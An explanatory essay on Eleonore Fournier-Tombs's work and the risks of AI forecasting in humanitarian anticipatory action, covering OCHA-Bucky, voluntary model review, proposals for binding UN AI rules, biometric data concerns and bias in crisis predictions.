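# Eleonore Fournier-Tombs on the risks of AI in humanitarian work and anticipatory action

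## Fournier-Tombs's work and how crisis forecasting is used

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs is a data scientist who works on the use of artificial intelligence in governments and international organisations, including in humanitarian crises. Fournier-Tombs helped model Covid-19 for the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA), which coordinates relief among UN agencies, charities and governments. Fournier-Tombs later led a programme on anticipatory action at UNU-CPR, the United Nations University's policy research centre, which advises the UN but runs no aid operations. *New York State replaces AI chief, names new chief digital officer* (Quinlan, 2026) reported on 12 January 2026 that the state had named Fournier-Tombs its chief AI officer. Carnegie Council's profile page *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, which has entries up to 3 November 2026, lists the same post.

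### Acting on a forecast

In ordinary relief, agencies assess needs and ask donors for money only after a disaster such as a flood has begun to do damage, and food or cash arrives some time later. In anticipatory action, they do the planning and fundraising before the disaster. UNDRR (2025), the UN's disaster risk reduction office, defines it as acting ahead of a predicted hazard to prevent or reduce the effects on lives, livelihoods and humanitarian needs before they fully unfold. UNDRR adds that it works best when the parties have agreed on the activities, triggers and decision rules beforehand, so that the money moves quickly.

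The trigger is the forecast value at which money and help go out. PreventionWeb gives the examples of a predicted wind speed for an approaching storm and a predicted volume of water in a river. Once the forecast reaches that value, nobody has to meet to decide whether the situation is serious enough to act.

In the UN's version, the process starts when the senior UN humanitarian official in a country asks the head of OCHA for a framework, a standing plan for one kind of shock. If the head of OCHA agrees, the official works out the details with OCHA, the government and aid organisations. According to CERF, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, they settle the thresholds and the forecasts behind them, the activities that staff can carry out between the trigger and the full impact, and the source of the money. An aid official interviewed in allAfrica's *COP30* in November 2025 called the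 planning the longest part, because it fixes who monitors the trigger, who gets what, when, and how much it costs. Someone then monitors the forecasts, and once one crosses the threshold, an activation notice unlocks the funds.

Two drought frameworks in West Africa use simple trigger rules. OCHA's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (2022) describes a go/no-go rule based on a seasonal rainfall forecast, with a threshold that combines the probability of below-average rain with the size of the area at risk. In neighbouring Niger, money from the emergency fund can go out as early as six months before the rainy season, according to the Anticipatory Action Working Group, Niger's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (2023). A cyclone gives days of warning at best, so the useful activities differ a good deal between hazards.

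The sums are still modest. OCHA's first coordinated framework, in Somalia in 2019, had an initial $15 million. CERF (2025) reports that by 15 November 2025 the fund had committed $124.7 million to 25 frameworks, covering an estimated 5.6 million people in 20 countries, and that in 2024 it supplied about half of all pre-arranged money for anticipatory action worldwide. From 2020 to the end of 2024, the fund set aside a cumulative $224 million but paid out $109 million, according to Humanitarian Action's *Anticipatory Action*. Such a gap is to be expected, since money under a framework is paid out only when a forecast reaches the set threshold.

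The forecast therefore matters more in anticipatory action than in ordinary relief, where an assessment on the ground can correct a bad prediction before anyone spends money. In anticipatory action, the money is spent even if the forecast crisis does not come (a false alarm), and it goes unspent if a crisis comes that no forecast predicted (a missed crisis).

### Where AI comes in

AI is used before the trigger is applied, to make the forecast and to work out whom the hazard will hurt. Applying a trigger doesn't require AI; anyone who has the rainfall forecast can apply the Burkina Faso rule by hand.

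Aid workers, researchers and technology specialists met in Heidelberg in June 2025 to discuss these uses, and Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action and artificial intelligence* reports the result. Machine-learning models can make hazard forecasts more accurate and more local, and can provide earlier warnings, which matters most for flash floods. They can also analyse satellite images to map weak housing, roads and access to clinics. Language models can translate warnings into minority languages or summarise a situation as it changes. The participants were less optimistic about predicting how a hazard will affect people. A forecast of heavy rain is of limited use without such a prediction, which requires records of past damage and local vulnerability. These records are patchy or do not exist in many high-risk areas, especially conflict zones.

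Forecasting is also used to predict forced displacement. The Danish Refugee Council built a machine-learning model called Foresight to do this. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, the OCHA unit where Fournier-Tombs had worked, reviewed the model under its voluntary Peer Review Framework.

At a Carnegie Council event in April 2026, Fournier-Tombs argued for looking at where people "are not getting access to humanitarian aid and social services" and asking whether AI could help there, rather than using it merely to replace what people already do well. On an earlier podcast, summarised in United Nations University's *How AI Is Tackling Climate Change*, Fournier-Tombs discussed forecasts of climate migration and argued that countries in the Global South need AI sectors strong enough to develop and keep their own specialists. Whether a particular tool fills a gap in aid or services depends on its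 model and data, and OCHA's Covid-19 model is a good case for studying this.

### From OCHA to UNU-CPR

Fournier-Tombs worked as a data scientist at OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data from 2018 to 2020, according to United Nations University's staff profile, *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*, and continued the Covid-19 work at the World Bank in 2020 and 2021. The World Bank post was in crisis and disaster risk finance and also covered food insecurity, crisis preparedness and conflict, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Eleonore Fournier-Tombs*.

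In 2023 UNU-CPR put Fournier-Tombs in charge of its new Anticipatory Action and Innovation programme. United Nations University's *UNU-CPR Strengthens its Foresight Capacity with Hiring of Senior Data Scientist* lists the programme's four themes: humanitarian response, peace and disarmament, health, and climate change. Later that year Fournier-Tombs also became research lead for the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 38 experts whom the Secretary-General had convened to advise on international governance of AI. At least at first, the programme did less forecasting than its name suggests. The university's *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body* notes that many of the programme's outputs so far had dealt with the ethics, policy and governance of AI.

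That drift had continued by November 2026, when the United Nations University programme's web page was titled *Digital and Frontier Technologies*. The page covered quantum computing, space technologies and biotechnology alongside AI, and the programme's statement of purpose no longer mentioned humanitarian forecasting.

### OCHA-Bucky, a worked example

When the Covid-19 pandemic began in March 2020, Afghanistan had 300 ventilators and two intensive-care units. Early models predicted a peak of up to 520,000 cases and 3,900 deaths a day by the start of summer. These figures come from *Investing in data saves lives*, by Mark Lowcock, then head of OCHA, and Raj Shah, then head of the Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation helped pay for OCHA's own model. It says the model was built because those made for Europe, the United States or China depended on age and medical conditions, and fitted poorly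 where hunger and other hardships also affect who falls gravely ill.

OCHA partnered with the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which already had a model of Covid-19 in the United States called Bucky. The adapted version, OCHA-Bucky, covered Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. It forecast cases, hospitalisations and deaths over two or four weeks.

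OCHA-Bucky uses a method that epidemiologists call SEIR, after the four groups into which it sorts a population. Susceptible people can catch the virus, exposed people have caught it but show no symptoms yet, infectious people can pass it on, and recovered people no longer can. A simulation moves people from one group to the next at set rates, and susceptible people become exposed faster when there are more infectious people or when those people have more contacts. OCHA-Bucky divides the infectious group into people with no symptoms, mild symptoms and severe symptoms, and some of the severely ill die. It is a "spatial" model because it runs this calculation for each age group in each district and then links the districts, so that an outbreak in one can spread to another. The modellers repeated every forecast many times with slightly different inputs to produce a range of outcomes.

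Each simulation run leaves out births, migration, vaccination and reinfection. Most of these omissions matter little over two or four weeks, but leaving out migration is the main concern in countries where fighting can empty a town in days.

Most of the ingenuity went into making up for figures that did not exist. Testing was scarce, so reported cases were far too few. Centre for Humanitarian Data's *OCHA-Bucky* (2020), the methodology paper, corrects for this with a ratio:

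$$\text{share of cases reported} = \frac{\text{expected death rate among cases}}{\text{observed death rate among cases}}$$

For example, a district's age structure might imply that 0.5 per cent of people with symptoms will die, when 2 per cent of reported cases have died. Officials have then most likely recorded only one case in four, so the model multiplies reported cases by four. Where deaths also go unrecorded, this correction is too small because the observed death rate is too low.

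The model similarly accounts for vulnerability. For each district, the Centre for Humanitarian Data compared the share of people who were short of food with the share who cooked indoors on solid fuel, and counted the larger share as vulnerable. It assumed that these people had one and a half times the usual risk of severe illness. The baseline risk for someone aged 50 to 64 was 4.5 per cent, so in a district where 40 per cent of people counted as vulnerable, the average for that age group would rise to 5.4 per cent.

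The modellers filled other data gaps with rougher estimates. In the United States they had mobile-phone data on how people moved between places. They had none for the six crisis countries, so they estimated movement from road maps, weighting each road by its lanes and typical speed and adjusting for distance and car ownership. Where no survey showed how much the age groups mixed, they used one from a similar country in the region. The baseline risks of hospitalisation and death came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The modellers marked the forecasts of intensive-care beds and ventilators as not validated for low- and middle-income countries, which was a problem for Afghanistan, where the shortage of both was a large part of the worry.

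The model's local detail also deserves some caution. When the Centre for Humanitarian Data announced the model, it stressed that the main parameters were estimated below the national level, since a single figure for a whole country is no help in deciding where to send supplies. But according to the methodology paper, the model took both the observed death rate and the speed of spread from national figures and applied them to every district. Case counts usually came by province, and the modellers divided them among districts by population. District forecasts therefore reflected real differences in age, vulnerability and roads, but much less of the local course of the epidemic.

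The Centre sent country offices a report every two weeks that turned the forecasts into risk levels (the methodology paper describes weekly projections). The forecasts covered a short period because of experience in Somalia, where each infected person at first passed the virus to about three others but to far fewer by late April 2020, so projections from February and March were soon useless. In Iraq, the breakdown by governorate showed that a national spike came mostly from Baghdad and a few governorates in the north-east. Officials could also use the model to test restrictions before imposing them. In the model, one general measure, such as masks or business closures, cut the virus's reproduction number by 40 per cent, two cut it by 60 per cent, and three or more by 70 per cent. Before adjusting for compliance, hand-washing stations therefore had the same modelled effect as a partial lockdown,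 which makes the model too crude for choosing between the two.

OCHA-Bucky supported planning. Its announced purpose was to inform short-term operational decisions, and the Centre did not present it as a trigger for releasing money. Lowcock and Shah credit it with helping Afghan officials prepare for a peak that came later and was flatter than other models had projected. However, they give no error figures, and one of them ran the agency that built the model while the other ran a foundation that funded it. Their article is more persuasive about gaps in the data. Figures on cardiovascular disease were four to seven years old in several poorer countries and did not exist for Sudan and South Sudan. Worldwide, about half of the data needed to respond well in humanitarian emergencies was missing.

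Lowcock and Shah list conditions such as diabetes among the model's inputs. But according to the October 2020 methodology paper, the modellers considered diabetes, heart disease and tuberculosis and left them out because these conditions track age and sex so closely that they added little. A later version may have included them. If not, the missing heart-disease data hurt the forecasts less than the article implies, and the weak case and death counts hurt them more.

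### Who wrote what

Fournier-Tombs's role in this work is unclear. The university credits Fournier-Tombs with contributing to OCHA's modelling of Covid-19 in countries in crisis, and the dates fit. But the methodology paper's acknowledgements list eleven people at Johns Hopkins and four on the Centre's side, but not Fournier-Tombs. An early contribution, or one to other Covid-19 work at the Centre, would explain the omission. Either way, OCHA-Bucky's design choices are those of the people named in the paper, and the model is better evidence about the field in which Fournier-Tombs worked than about Fournier-Tombs's own methods.

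Fournier-Tombs wrote the 2021 proposal for UN rules on the organisation's own AI and made the remarks at public events. The university's profile also lists several 2023 policy briefs under Fournier-Tombs's name, including briefs on synthetic data for training AI models, AI-powered disinformation and a global architecture for AI, but it does not show whether anyone else helped to write them. A January 2024 report on predictive technologies in conflict prevention appears on the programme's page but not among the profile's publications, which run from 2022 to April 2024, so it is safer to treat it as colleagues' work. Fournier-Tombs coordinated research for the High-Level Advisory Body, whose members made the recommendations.

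The distinction matters most for AI personas, which are chatbots or avatars built to answer as someone else would, such as a refugee in a given camp. Eduardo Albrecht, an anthropologist at Mercy University, co-founded Dublr, a company that builds "synthetic samples" of populations for governments to consult. At the April 2026 event, Albrecht argued for these samples, provided citizens can check and correct how they are represented. Fournier-Tombs, who moderated, called the idea "very interesting and a little controversial" and summed it up as a proposal to experiment. Fournier-Tombs described Albrecht's views and those of the other panellist, the more sceptical Alexis Crews, as important perspectives, without endorsing either.

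## Whether the UN needs binding rules for its own AI

In 2021 Fournier-Tombs argued that the UN should write a regulation for its own use of AI that would bind its agencies. The argument appeared in an article in *Big Data & Society* and a shorter essay in The Conversation, which is also online at The Next Web as *Why the United Nations urgently needs its own regulation for AI* (2021). At the time, agencies could ask OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data for an outside review of a predictive model, but they were not required to request one or to act on its findings.

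### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission had just published its draft AI law, which classed systems as high-risk if their use could seriously affect safety or rights. Before anyone could use such a system, its developers would have to describe the model and its data and explain how they would deal with accuracy, privacy and discrimination. Fournier-Tombs compared this to the approval of a new drug or car.

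The draft's high-risk uses included biometric identification (recognising people by fingerprints, irises or faces), deciding who is eligible for public assistance, and dispatching emergency services. According to the essay, UN agencies were already using AI for all of these. But the EU has no jurisdiction over the UN, so a refugee in a UN-run camp would lack the protection the law gave a benefit claimant in France. The UN did have ethical guidance, such as the Centre's Peer Review Framework. Fournier-Tombs argued that without legal force, such tools are "merely best practices with no means of enforcement".

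The essay also argues that binding rules would help developers. UN data scientists have to vouch for each of their tools to colleagues who have good reason to be wary. Fournier-Tombs thought many tools had been abandoned for this reason, and that a clear route to authorisation would let the good ones into use. The journal article adds that a UN regulation could be a model for national laws, as EU rules often are. The law-journal article *A Technological Threat to Human Rights* likewise holds that binding UN rules would protect the public and encourage innovation.

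The essay supports the claim about high-risk uses well for biometrics, where it gives cases, but it gives none for eligibility decisions or emergency dispatch. Several of the UN projects it names were built to anticipate crises, and a forecast for a whole district differs from a decision about one person's benefits.

The comparison with drug approval also makes the EU's system sound stricter than it is. A drug company has to convince a regulator before it can sell a drug. For most high-risk uses of AI outside biometrics, EU law lets developers assess their own systems against the requirements, and national authorities can fine them later for mistakes. A UN version would therefore depend on someone outside each agency who could investigate the agency and order it to stop using a system. The essay does not say who that would be. This is a serious gap, since the UN has immunity from national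 courts and its larger agencies answer to their own governing bodies.

### Biometrics and private contractors

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had a biometric database with records of 7.1 million refugees, according to the essay. Loiselle notes in *UNHCR and Biometrics* that the agency has used digital technologies, including biometrics, for several decades. An iris scan lets staff confirm that the person collecting aid is the person they registered, even if that person fled without papers.

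The same permanence makes the data dangerous. People can't replace their irises as they would a stolen card, and a record that proves someone's identity to an aid worker can also prove it to a government they are fleeing. Data that an agency collects for one purpose also tends to be used for others. *A Technological Threat to Human Rights* gives the example of the European Commission's database of asylum seekers, which initially had protections but later became available to Europol and other law-enforcement agencies.

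The essay's next case is Yemen, where the World Food Programme (WFP) drew criticism in 2019 for using biometrics to distribute aid. WFP wanted biometric registration to stop people diverting food, which was a real problem. The Houthi authorities objected to WFP's control of the data, and that June WFP suspended part of its aid in territory they held. A hungry family that dislikes the scan has nowhere else to go, so its consent doesn't mean very much, and in this case families lost aid because of a dispute between two institutions.

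In the same year, WFP signed a US$45 million contract with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Palantir also worked for US immigration enforcement, and according to the essay, Amnesty International and other watchdogs had raised human-rights concerns about the company. WFP said at the time that Palantir would not get data identifying individual recipients. That reduces the risk but does not remove it, because analysts can sometimes re-identify people in records without names. Even group totals can do harm in a conflict, for instance by revealing to an armed group where a minority has taken shelter.

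These cases support binding rules, though more on data than on AI. Most of the harm would come from collecting, keeping and sharing records, and would be much the same without machine learning. The UN already had some rules, including a UNHCR data-protection policy from 2015. In *Project Jetson*, a university case study, Holmstrom reports that the team behind UNHCR's displacement model for Somalia anonymised its partners' data and pooled it by month and region to comply with the agency's policies. But the original data stayed on UNHCR's network, and Holmstrom asks whether the refugees had agreed to agencies sharing it with each other. A refugee who thinks UNHCR has broken its own policy can complain to UNHCR but generally can't sue it. AI rules that each agency enforced on itself would have the same weakness.

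### The case for voluntary review

The main alternative to regulation is the kind of review that the Centre for Humanitarian Data already offers. Poirier, in *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, describes it as "advisory support" and stresses that it gives technologists and aid workers a common terminology. The Centre for Humanitarian Data revised the procedure in 2020, after tests with the Danish Refugee Council and 510, the Dutch Red Cross's data team, and updated it again in May 2021. The 2020 version has five steps:

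1. The organisation that built the model, or plans to use it, fills in a Model Card, which covers the intended use, how the developers built and tested the model, and whether it is ready for use.
2. A technical expert from elsewhere examines the model and records its strengths and weaknesses.
3. The organisation submits an implementation plan, which sets out what people will do when the model gives a certain result.
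4. An ethics expert draws up a matrix of the people with a stake in the model and the ways it could fail, colours each concern by priority, and recommends remedies.
5. The Centre issues a final report.

The ethical matrix is the most original part. The Centre for Humanitarian Data adapted it from the work of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about harmful algorithms. Reviewers use it to consider the same error from the perspectives of different groups. The first draft, *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), gives the example of a model whose missed crises are unacceptable to the people affected, while its false alarms are unacceptable to a donor. Statistical tests cannot settle which error matters more.

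Voluntary review has some advantages. A small team can bring an unfinished model and get advice while there is still time to change it. In the 2019 draft, the client decides whether to publish the results, so a team with doubts about its model risks little by asking. A regulator would also often have nothing to approve. When the Danish Refugee Council submitted its Foresight model in 2020, nobody had yet decided what actions the forecasts would lead to. The Centre for Humanitarian Data explains in *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* that it could not assess the ethical risks of such a model, so it did only the first two steps of the review, from July to August.

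Full reviews have taken much longer than the one to two months the 2019 draft allowed. The review of OCHA's drought trigger for Burkina Faso began in May 2022 and ended in December. The technical expert had finished by July, but the implementation plan didn't come until October and the ethical matrix until November. A review of 510's typhoon model for the Philippines ran from September 2021 to July 2022, although OCHA's framework there was for 2021 and 2022. An agency can't count on a full review being finished before the next rainy or typhoon season.

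Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) helps explain the delays. The Partnership, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, held four workshops with the Centre's team about the procedure. Reviewers were volunteers working in their spare time, and moderators found it hard to give them deadlines. Clients found the Model Card tedious and often had to collect the answers from several organisations. It is unclear from this whether compulsory review would be even slower. It would bring more models and more paperwork, but a UN that required reviews would presumably have to pay the reviewers, and relying on unpaid labour seems to cause much of the present delay.

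The workshops also revealed a problem that more money would not fix. Clients were hesitant to open their models to scrutiny, might leave unflattering facts off the Model Card, and did not have to make any changes afterwards. Reviewers wondered whether anyone used their recommendations. One suggestion, close to Fournier-Tombs's position, was to stress "the stick rather than the carrots" and tell agencies that using a model without review is irresponsible. These are impressions from workshops with a very small team (three or four people answered the surveys), so they don't show how common each problem was. But one would expect such problems when review is voluntary, because organisations with more to hide have less reason to volunteer.

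The Burkina Faso review shows the system's strengths and weaknesses. OCHA submitted its own trigger for review and published the unflattering report. The ethics reviewer found no analysis of risks and harms against benefits, and no way for a person to stop the trigger, although an evaluation of earlier work in Ethiopia had recommended one. The plan included little about affected communities, and it left out the Est region, which was at high risk on several counts, without explanation. It was also unclear whether the $15 million pilot would take money from more urgent needs in a badly underfunded relief operation.

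The list was about as thorough as a regulator could have asked for, but the report could only recommend that OCHA "investigate the possibility" of a stop mechanism, and the technical reviewer had already judged the model ready to pilot. There was also a conflict of interest, because the Centre runs the reviews and its analysts had built the model. Outside reviewers from the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre and the British government's former aid department gave some protection against this, but nobody independent was responsible for checking whether OCHA fixed the faults.

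### Why Jetson stopped

Fournier-Tombs gives Jetson, UNHCR's displacement model for Somalia, as an example of a tool that lacked a route into use. According to the essay, Jetson had apparently had no updates since 2019 and seemed unlikely to enter UNHCR's operations unless a new regulatory system could certify it. This hopeful claim about what certification would do rests on weak evidence.

In 2011, drought and war drove nearly 2,000 Somalis a day into camps in Ethiopia, and one group of camps spent its yearly budget for nutritional screening and protection within a few months. When drought returned in 2017, field staff asked for a way to forecast the next wave of arrivals. The resulting model, trained on past data about violence, rainfall, market prices and movements of people, predicted arrivals in each of Somalia's 18 regions a month ahead.

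The project was difficult from the start. In an interview with UNHCR, Sofia Kyriazi, an AI engineer on the project, said results were often "completely off" even though the team had trained the model on all the available data. The team did not know whether it needed more data or a different method, and for a time it limited the work to one region, Bay. According to Holmstrom, UNHCR's website later reported accurate predictions for 11 of the 18 regions as of 2018. Holmstrom thinks these predictions let the agency move resources between camps in advance, but gives no example.

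The published comparison of predictions with actual arrivals ends in April 2019. That July, UNHCR's *Project Jetson* site still gave the goal as covering more regions and releasing a package that partners could install. Holmstrom infers that the updates stopped because of problems with the data. This is not UNHCR's own account, but it fits the Jetson team's acknowledgement that figures from active conflict zones were often late, incomplete or missing. A model that forecasts one month ahead is useless if last month's figures have not arrived.

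Certification would not have produced the missing figures. Jetson also stopped publishing before there was a review to pass, since the first draft of the Peer Review Framework came out in September 2019. It probably would not have needed a certificate under rules like the EU's either, because the EU's high-risk list covers systems that assess individual migrants and their asylum claims, not estimates of how many people will reach a region next month.

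The Danish Refugee Council had no binding certificate for its Foresight model either. Angenendt and Koch (2024) report in *Migration forecasting* that by April 2024 Foresight covered 26 countries, and the council was using a second model to produce regular displacement forecasts for aid workers in five African countries. Foresight forecasts one to three years ahead, so a late monthly figure matters less. It had also passed a voluntary technical review by UNHCR's Jetson team, whose own tool is no longer updated.

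Fournier-Tombs's argument about trust in general is stronger. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-innovation lab, helped extend Jetson's forecasts from one month to three. Its staff found it hard to compare predictive models without a standard language or framework, so they wrote "modelling cards". In a notice on the project's code page, UNHCR says that it does not endorse the accuracy or reliability of any analysis people draw from the predictions, and that they rely on it at their own risk. A camp manager could hardly plan a budget on those terms. A duty to certify would have forced UNHCR either to vouch for the model or to say openly that it was an experiment, which is what UNHCR calls it elsewhere.

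But lack of trust is only one reason forecasts don't inform decisions. Angenendt, Koch and Tjaden (2023), in *Predicting Irregular Migration*, drew on conversations with 26 people in German ministries, European institutions, research groups and charities. They found no established channels for bringing forecasts into political decisions, and concluded that money would be better spent on improving data than on a succession of new tools. Much of this evidence is about governments, and Angenendt and Koch think humanitarian agencies are further ahead. Still, an agency can certify a model without making anyone responsible for using it. Anticipatory action avoids this problem by using triggers agreed in advance.

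### What has changed since 2021

The EU adopted its law as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Article 2 exempts international organisations only where they use AI in cooperation with the EU or its members on law enforcement or judicial matters, and only if they provide adequate safeguards for people's rights. The Commission's draft had a similarly narrow clause, so the essay overstated the exemption when it said that the law did not apply to international organisations. Its practical conclusion still holds, because the UN's immunity protects it from enforcement and the law would in most cases not cover an agency's use of AI in a camp in Yemen or Somalia. A contractor that sells a high-risk system in the EU must comply there, and a UN agency that buys the same product could ask for the paperwork.

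In 2022, the heads of UN agencies endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI. These include doing no harm, using AI only where necessary and proportionate, protecting personal data and keeping humans in control. They also call for impact assessments and audits. The principles gave the UN system a common standard, which it lacked when Fournier-Tombs wrote. But each agency applies them to itself, and they don't create a body that must approve systems before use.

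Fournier-Tombs's own work moved towards rules for AI beyond the UN's own systems. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) addresses global governance of AI, the subject of the High-Level Advisory Body. Progress on global governance need not bring progress on narrower questions such as how WFP should choose a contractor. On the UN's own use of AI, UNHCR published *Utilising AI and Emerging Technologies in Humanitarian Operations* (Gilbert, 2025), a legal scholar's study of AI in the response to forced displacement from a human-rights perspective. It is part of a research series, so it does not bind the agency's staff.

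The UN has supplied the shared principles that Fournier-Tombs proposed in 2021, and the Centre's voluntary templates cover much of the documentation she wanted. As of late 2026, the UN system as a whole does not appear to require authorisation before use or to have outside enforcement, which were the point of having a regulation. The regulation was also meant to set an example for national laws, but the EU has already done that.

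The evidence supports a narrower rule than the one Fournier-Tombs proposed. Compulsory approval for every experimental model would burden teams like Jetson's, and it would not have solved that team's main problem. The case for compulsory approval is much stronger when a system identifies individuals or releases money, because mistakes then affect people directly and they have little power to object. For those systems, the UN could require a finished ethical review before use, publish the result, and give someone outside the agency the power to delay deployment until the agency fixes serious faults. In Burkina Faso, that would have meant settling the question of a stop mechanism before the pilot began.

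## Whether crisis forecasts are reliable and fair enough to act on

Fournier-Tombs values forecasting because it gives governments and aid agencies time to prepare for what people will need. In a UN Environment Programme podcast on climate migration, summarised by United Nations University, Fournier-Tombs also cited saving energy and cutting waste as uses of AI. Fournier-Tombs called for more AI specialists in the Global South so that early intervention would be available everywhere. These specialists would probably improve the forecasts too, since a local analyst is more likely to notice when a dataset leaves out a nomadic group.

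Climate migration is the hardest of these to forecast. UNHCR's *Predicting forced displacement in the context of climate change* notes that journalists and academics regularly cite figures of 200 million to 1 billion climate migrants, but that there is little empirical evidence for them. Families that leave after years of poor rain usually have other reasons too, so they are rarely counted in statistics as displaced by climate. The forecasts that agencies can use cover the coming months rather than decades.

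### The UN's conflict tools

The main study of forecasting from Fournier-Tombs's programme is *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (Albrecht, 2023), by a colleague, the anthropologist Eduardo Albrecht. It reviews the tools that UN departments use and finds that most of them don't predict anything. Qatalog, which scans radio talk shows and Twitter posts in 39 languages, and Sparrow, which separates real political talk on Twitter from bot output, both describe the present. Commercial vendors promise early warning from social media, but internet coverage tends to be thin where there is fighting.

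Peacekeepers also log incidents in a database called SAGE, and researchers have suggested using it to map the probability of clashes in each district. As of 2023 the UN had not done so. The entries vary in quality between places and over time, and they cover events but not the people or circumstances behind them. Some of the information comes from local informants, whom armed groups might attack if they learned that the UN uses these reports to decide where to send peacekeepers.

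Even the design of a form can distort a prediction. The UN mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo merged many of the armed groups known as Mayi-Mayi into one category to simplify data entry. A model trained on those entries could link attacks by unrelated groups.

Albrecht also describes three problems that better data would not solve. First, a model uses data mostly about other people to predict what one group will do. Second, the downsides of acting on a prediction are immediate and real, while the benefits are future and hypothetical. Third, models treat events as the product of outside causes, which leaves little room for people to change their minds. The first problem is more serious for peacekeeping, where a prediction can put a group under surveillance, than for aid, where it usually brings food or cash.

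Albrecht advises testing models in a controlled setting, such as the UN Futures Lab, and approving them before wider use, as regulators do with medical innovations. Fournier-Tombs made a similar proposal in 2021. But Albrecht assumes that academic tools can already predict conflict accurately and that the UN mainly lacks procedures for adopting them, a much more optimistic view than OCHA's analysts had taken.

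### How bias enters a forecast

A model can't learn from people who are missing from its records. UNHCR's 2026 model of displacement in 25 African countries uses records of refugees and asylum-seekers who crossed a border and registered. According to UNHCR, 10.4 million people from these countries did so between 2009 and 2024, while conflict displaced 89.1 million people inside their own countries. UNHCR left out the larger group because nobody had data on it by month and small area. The model can therefore show no displacement from a district whose people all flee to the next town.

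Bias also comes from proxies, which modellers use in place of things they can't measure. Only a third of UNHCR's registration records include a refugee's precise place of origin. For many of the others, UNHCR estimated it partly from the number of buildings visible in satellite images. That is reasonable for farming villages, but herders who move with their animals leave fewer buildings to count. The model also estimates inequality from lights at night, and its figures on child health date from 2000.

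Models trained elsewhere are a third source of bias. *Local transplantation, adaptation, and creation of AI models for public health policy* (Fournier-Tombs, 2023) proposes assessing each part of an AI system by whether its developers brought it in from elsewhere, adapted it or created it locally. The paper applies this approach to models from the Covid-19 pandemic. Assessing each part separately helps with a model such as OCHA-Bucky, which uses American hospitalisation risks and local food data.

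Fournier-Tombs has also written about gender bias in AI. *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich, 2023) cites the finding that facial recognition systems in the United States had very high error rates for women of colour because the training data was so narrow. It also mentions discrimination against women by software used in hiring and finance. Something similar could happen in crisis forecasting. If surveyors mostly interview male heads of household, a hunger model will have little data on whether the women in those households eat less.

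Synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, can fill gaps in a dataset and lets researchers work without exposing real people. Marwala and colleagues illustrate the first use with invented numbers. Their dataset has 20 men and 12 women, and the model is 97 per cent accurate for men and 65 per cent for women. Adding eight artificial records of women raises the accuracy for women to 85 per cent. Even in this idealised case, the model remains less accurate for women because the artificial records are not as good as real ones.

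The generator learns from existing records, so it copies their faults. If all 12 women lived in the capital, the eight artificial ones will probably resemble women in the capital. A generator that copies its source records too closely can also reveal the identities of the real people in them. The brief recommends labelling synthetic data, publishing measures of its quality and using real data where possible. In *Algorithm Bias*, Marwala (2023) went further and called synthetic data an option of last resort. Fournier-Tombs later co-wrote *Recommendations on the Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (de Wilde, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which notes that developers mostly combine synthetic data with real data. In crisis forecasting, synthetic data might give a model more examples of rare events such as mass flight, but it can't reveal a crisis that nobody recorded.

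### An invented example of over-reliance

Suppose an agency monitors 1,000 district-months (one district for one month each), and crises occur in 50 of them. Its model detects 80 per cent of the crises and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other district-months. This produces 40 correct alarms, 95 false ones and 10 missed crises. Only about 30 per cent of the alarms are correct, because district-months without a crisis far outnumber those with one.

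Now suppose that 200 of those district-months, with 10 of the crises, belong to a group with poor records, and that the model catches only half of that group's crises. If it does slightly better elsewhere, the overall figures stay exactly the same:

| | All districts | Poorly recorded group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| District-months | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Crises | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Crises caught | 40 | 5 | 35 |
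| Crises missed | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 | 76 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 30% | 21% | 32% |

The group accounts for a fifth of the crises but half of the missed ones. An agency that publishes only the 80 per cent figure would not discover this disparity.

Albrecht warns of automation bias, the tendency to be less critical of a suggestion when it comes from an automated system. In this example, an official who trusts every alarm will be wrong seven times out of ten. Staff will see the false alarms and probably learn to doubt them. It is harder to learn to doubt the absence of an alarm, because a crisis occurs in only 10 of the 865 months without one. For the poorly recorded group, however, a crisis occurs in 5 of 176 such months, about four times the rate for everyone else. If aid workers go only where there are alarms, they may not be there to record the crises the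 model missed, and the next model will have the same gap in its training data.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events. In this example, the model is right in 895 of the 1,000 months, but a model that never raised an alarm would be right in 950, even though it would miss every crisis.

### OCHA's review of conflict prediction

OCHA had used anticipatory action for climate shocks and disease outbreaks, and its leaders asked whether it could also work for conflict. In *Assessing the technical feasibility of conflict prediction for anticipatory action* (Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2022), OCHA's data team reviewed the research and saw no immediate use for conflict models in triggering aid.

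Ongoing conflict is a very good predictor of further conflict. The Centre for Humanitarian Data compared a complex model from the Water, Peace and Security partnership with a simple one that used only ongoing conflict. The simple model scored 0.55 and the complex one 0.42 on a precision-recall measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model identifies more crises with fewer false alarms. Models were much worse at predicting new conflicts, which is when a warning would be most useful. If current fighting is the best predictor of where fighting will occur next month, an agency can reach most of the people at risk by sending aid to places already in conflict. This approach doesn't suit floods, because the location of a current flood is a poor guide to where the next one will be.

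The second reason is that the models don't predict what an aid agency needs to know. Some count a single death in a country in a month as conflict, and nobody can work out from such a forecast how many people will need food.

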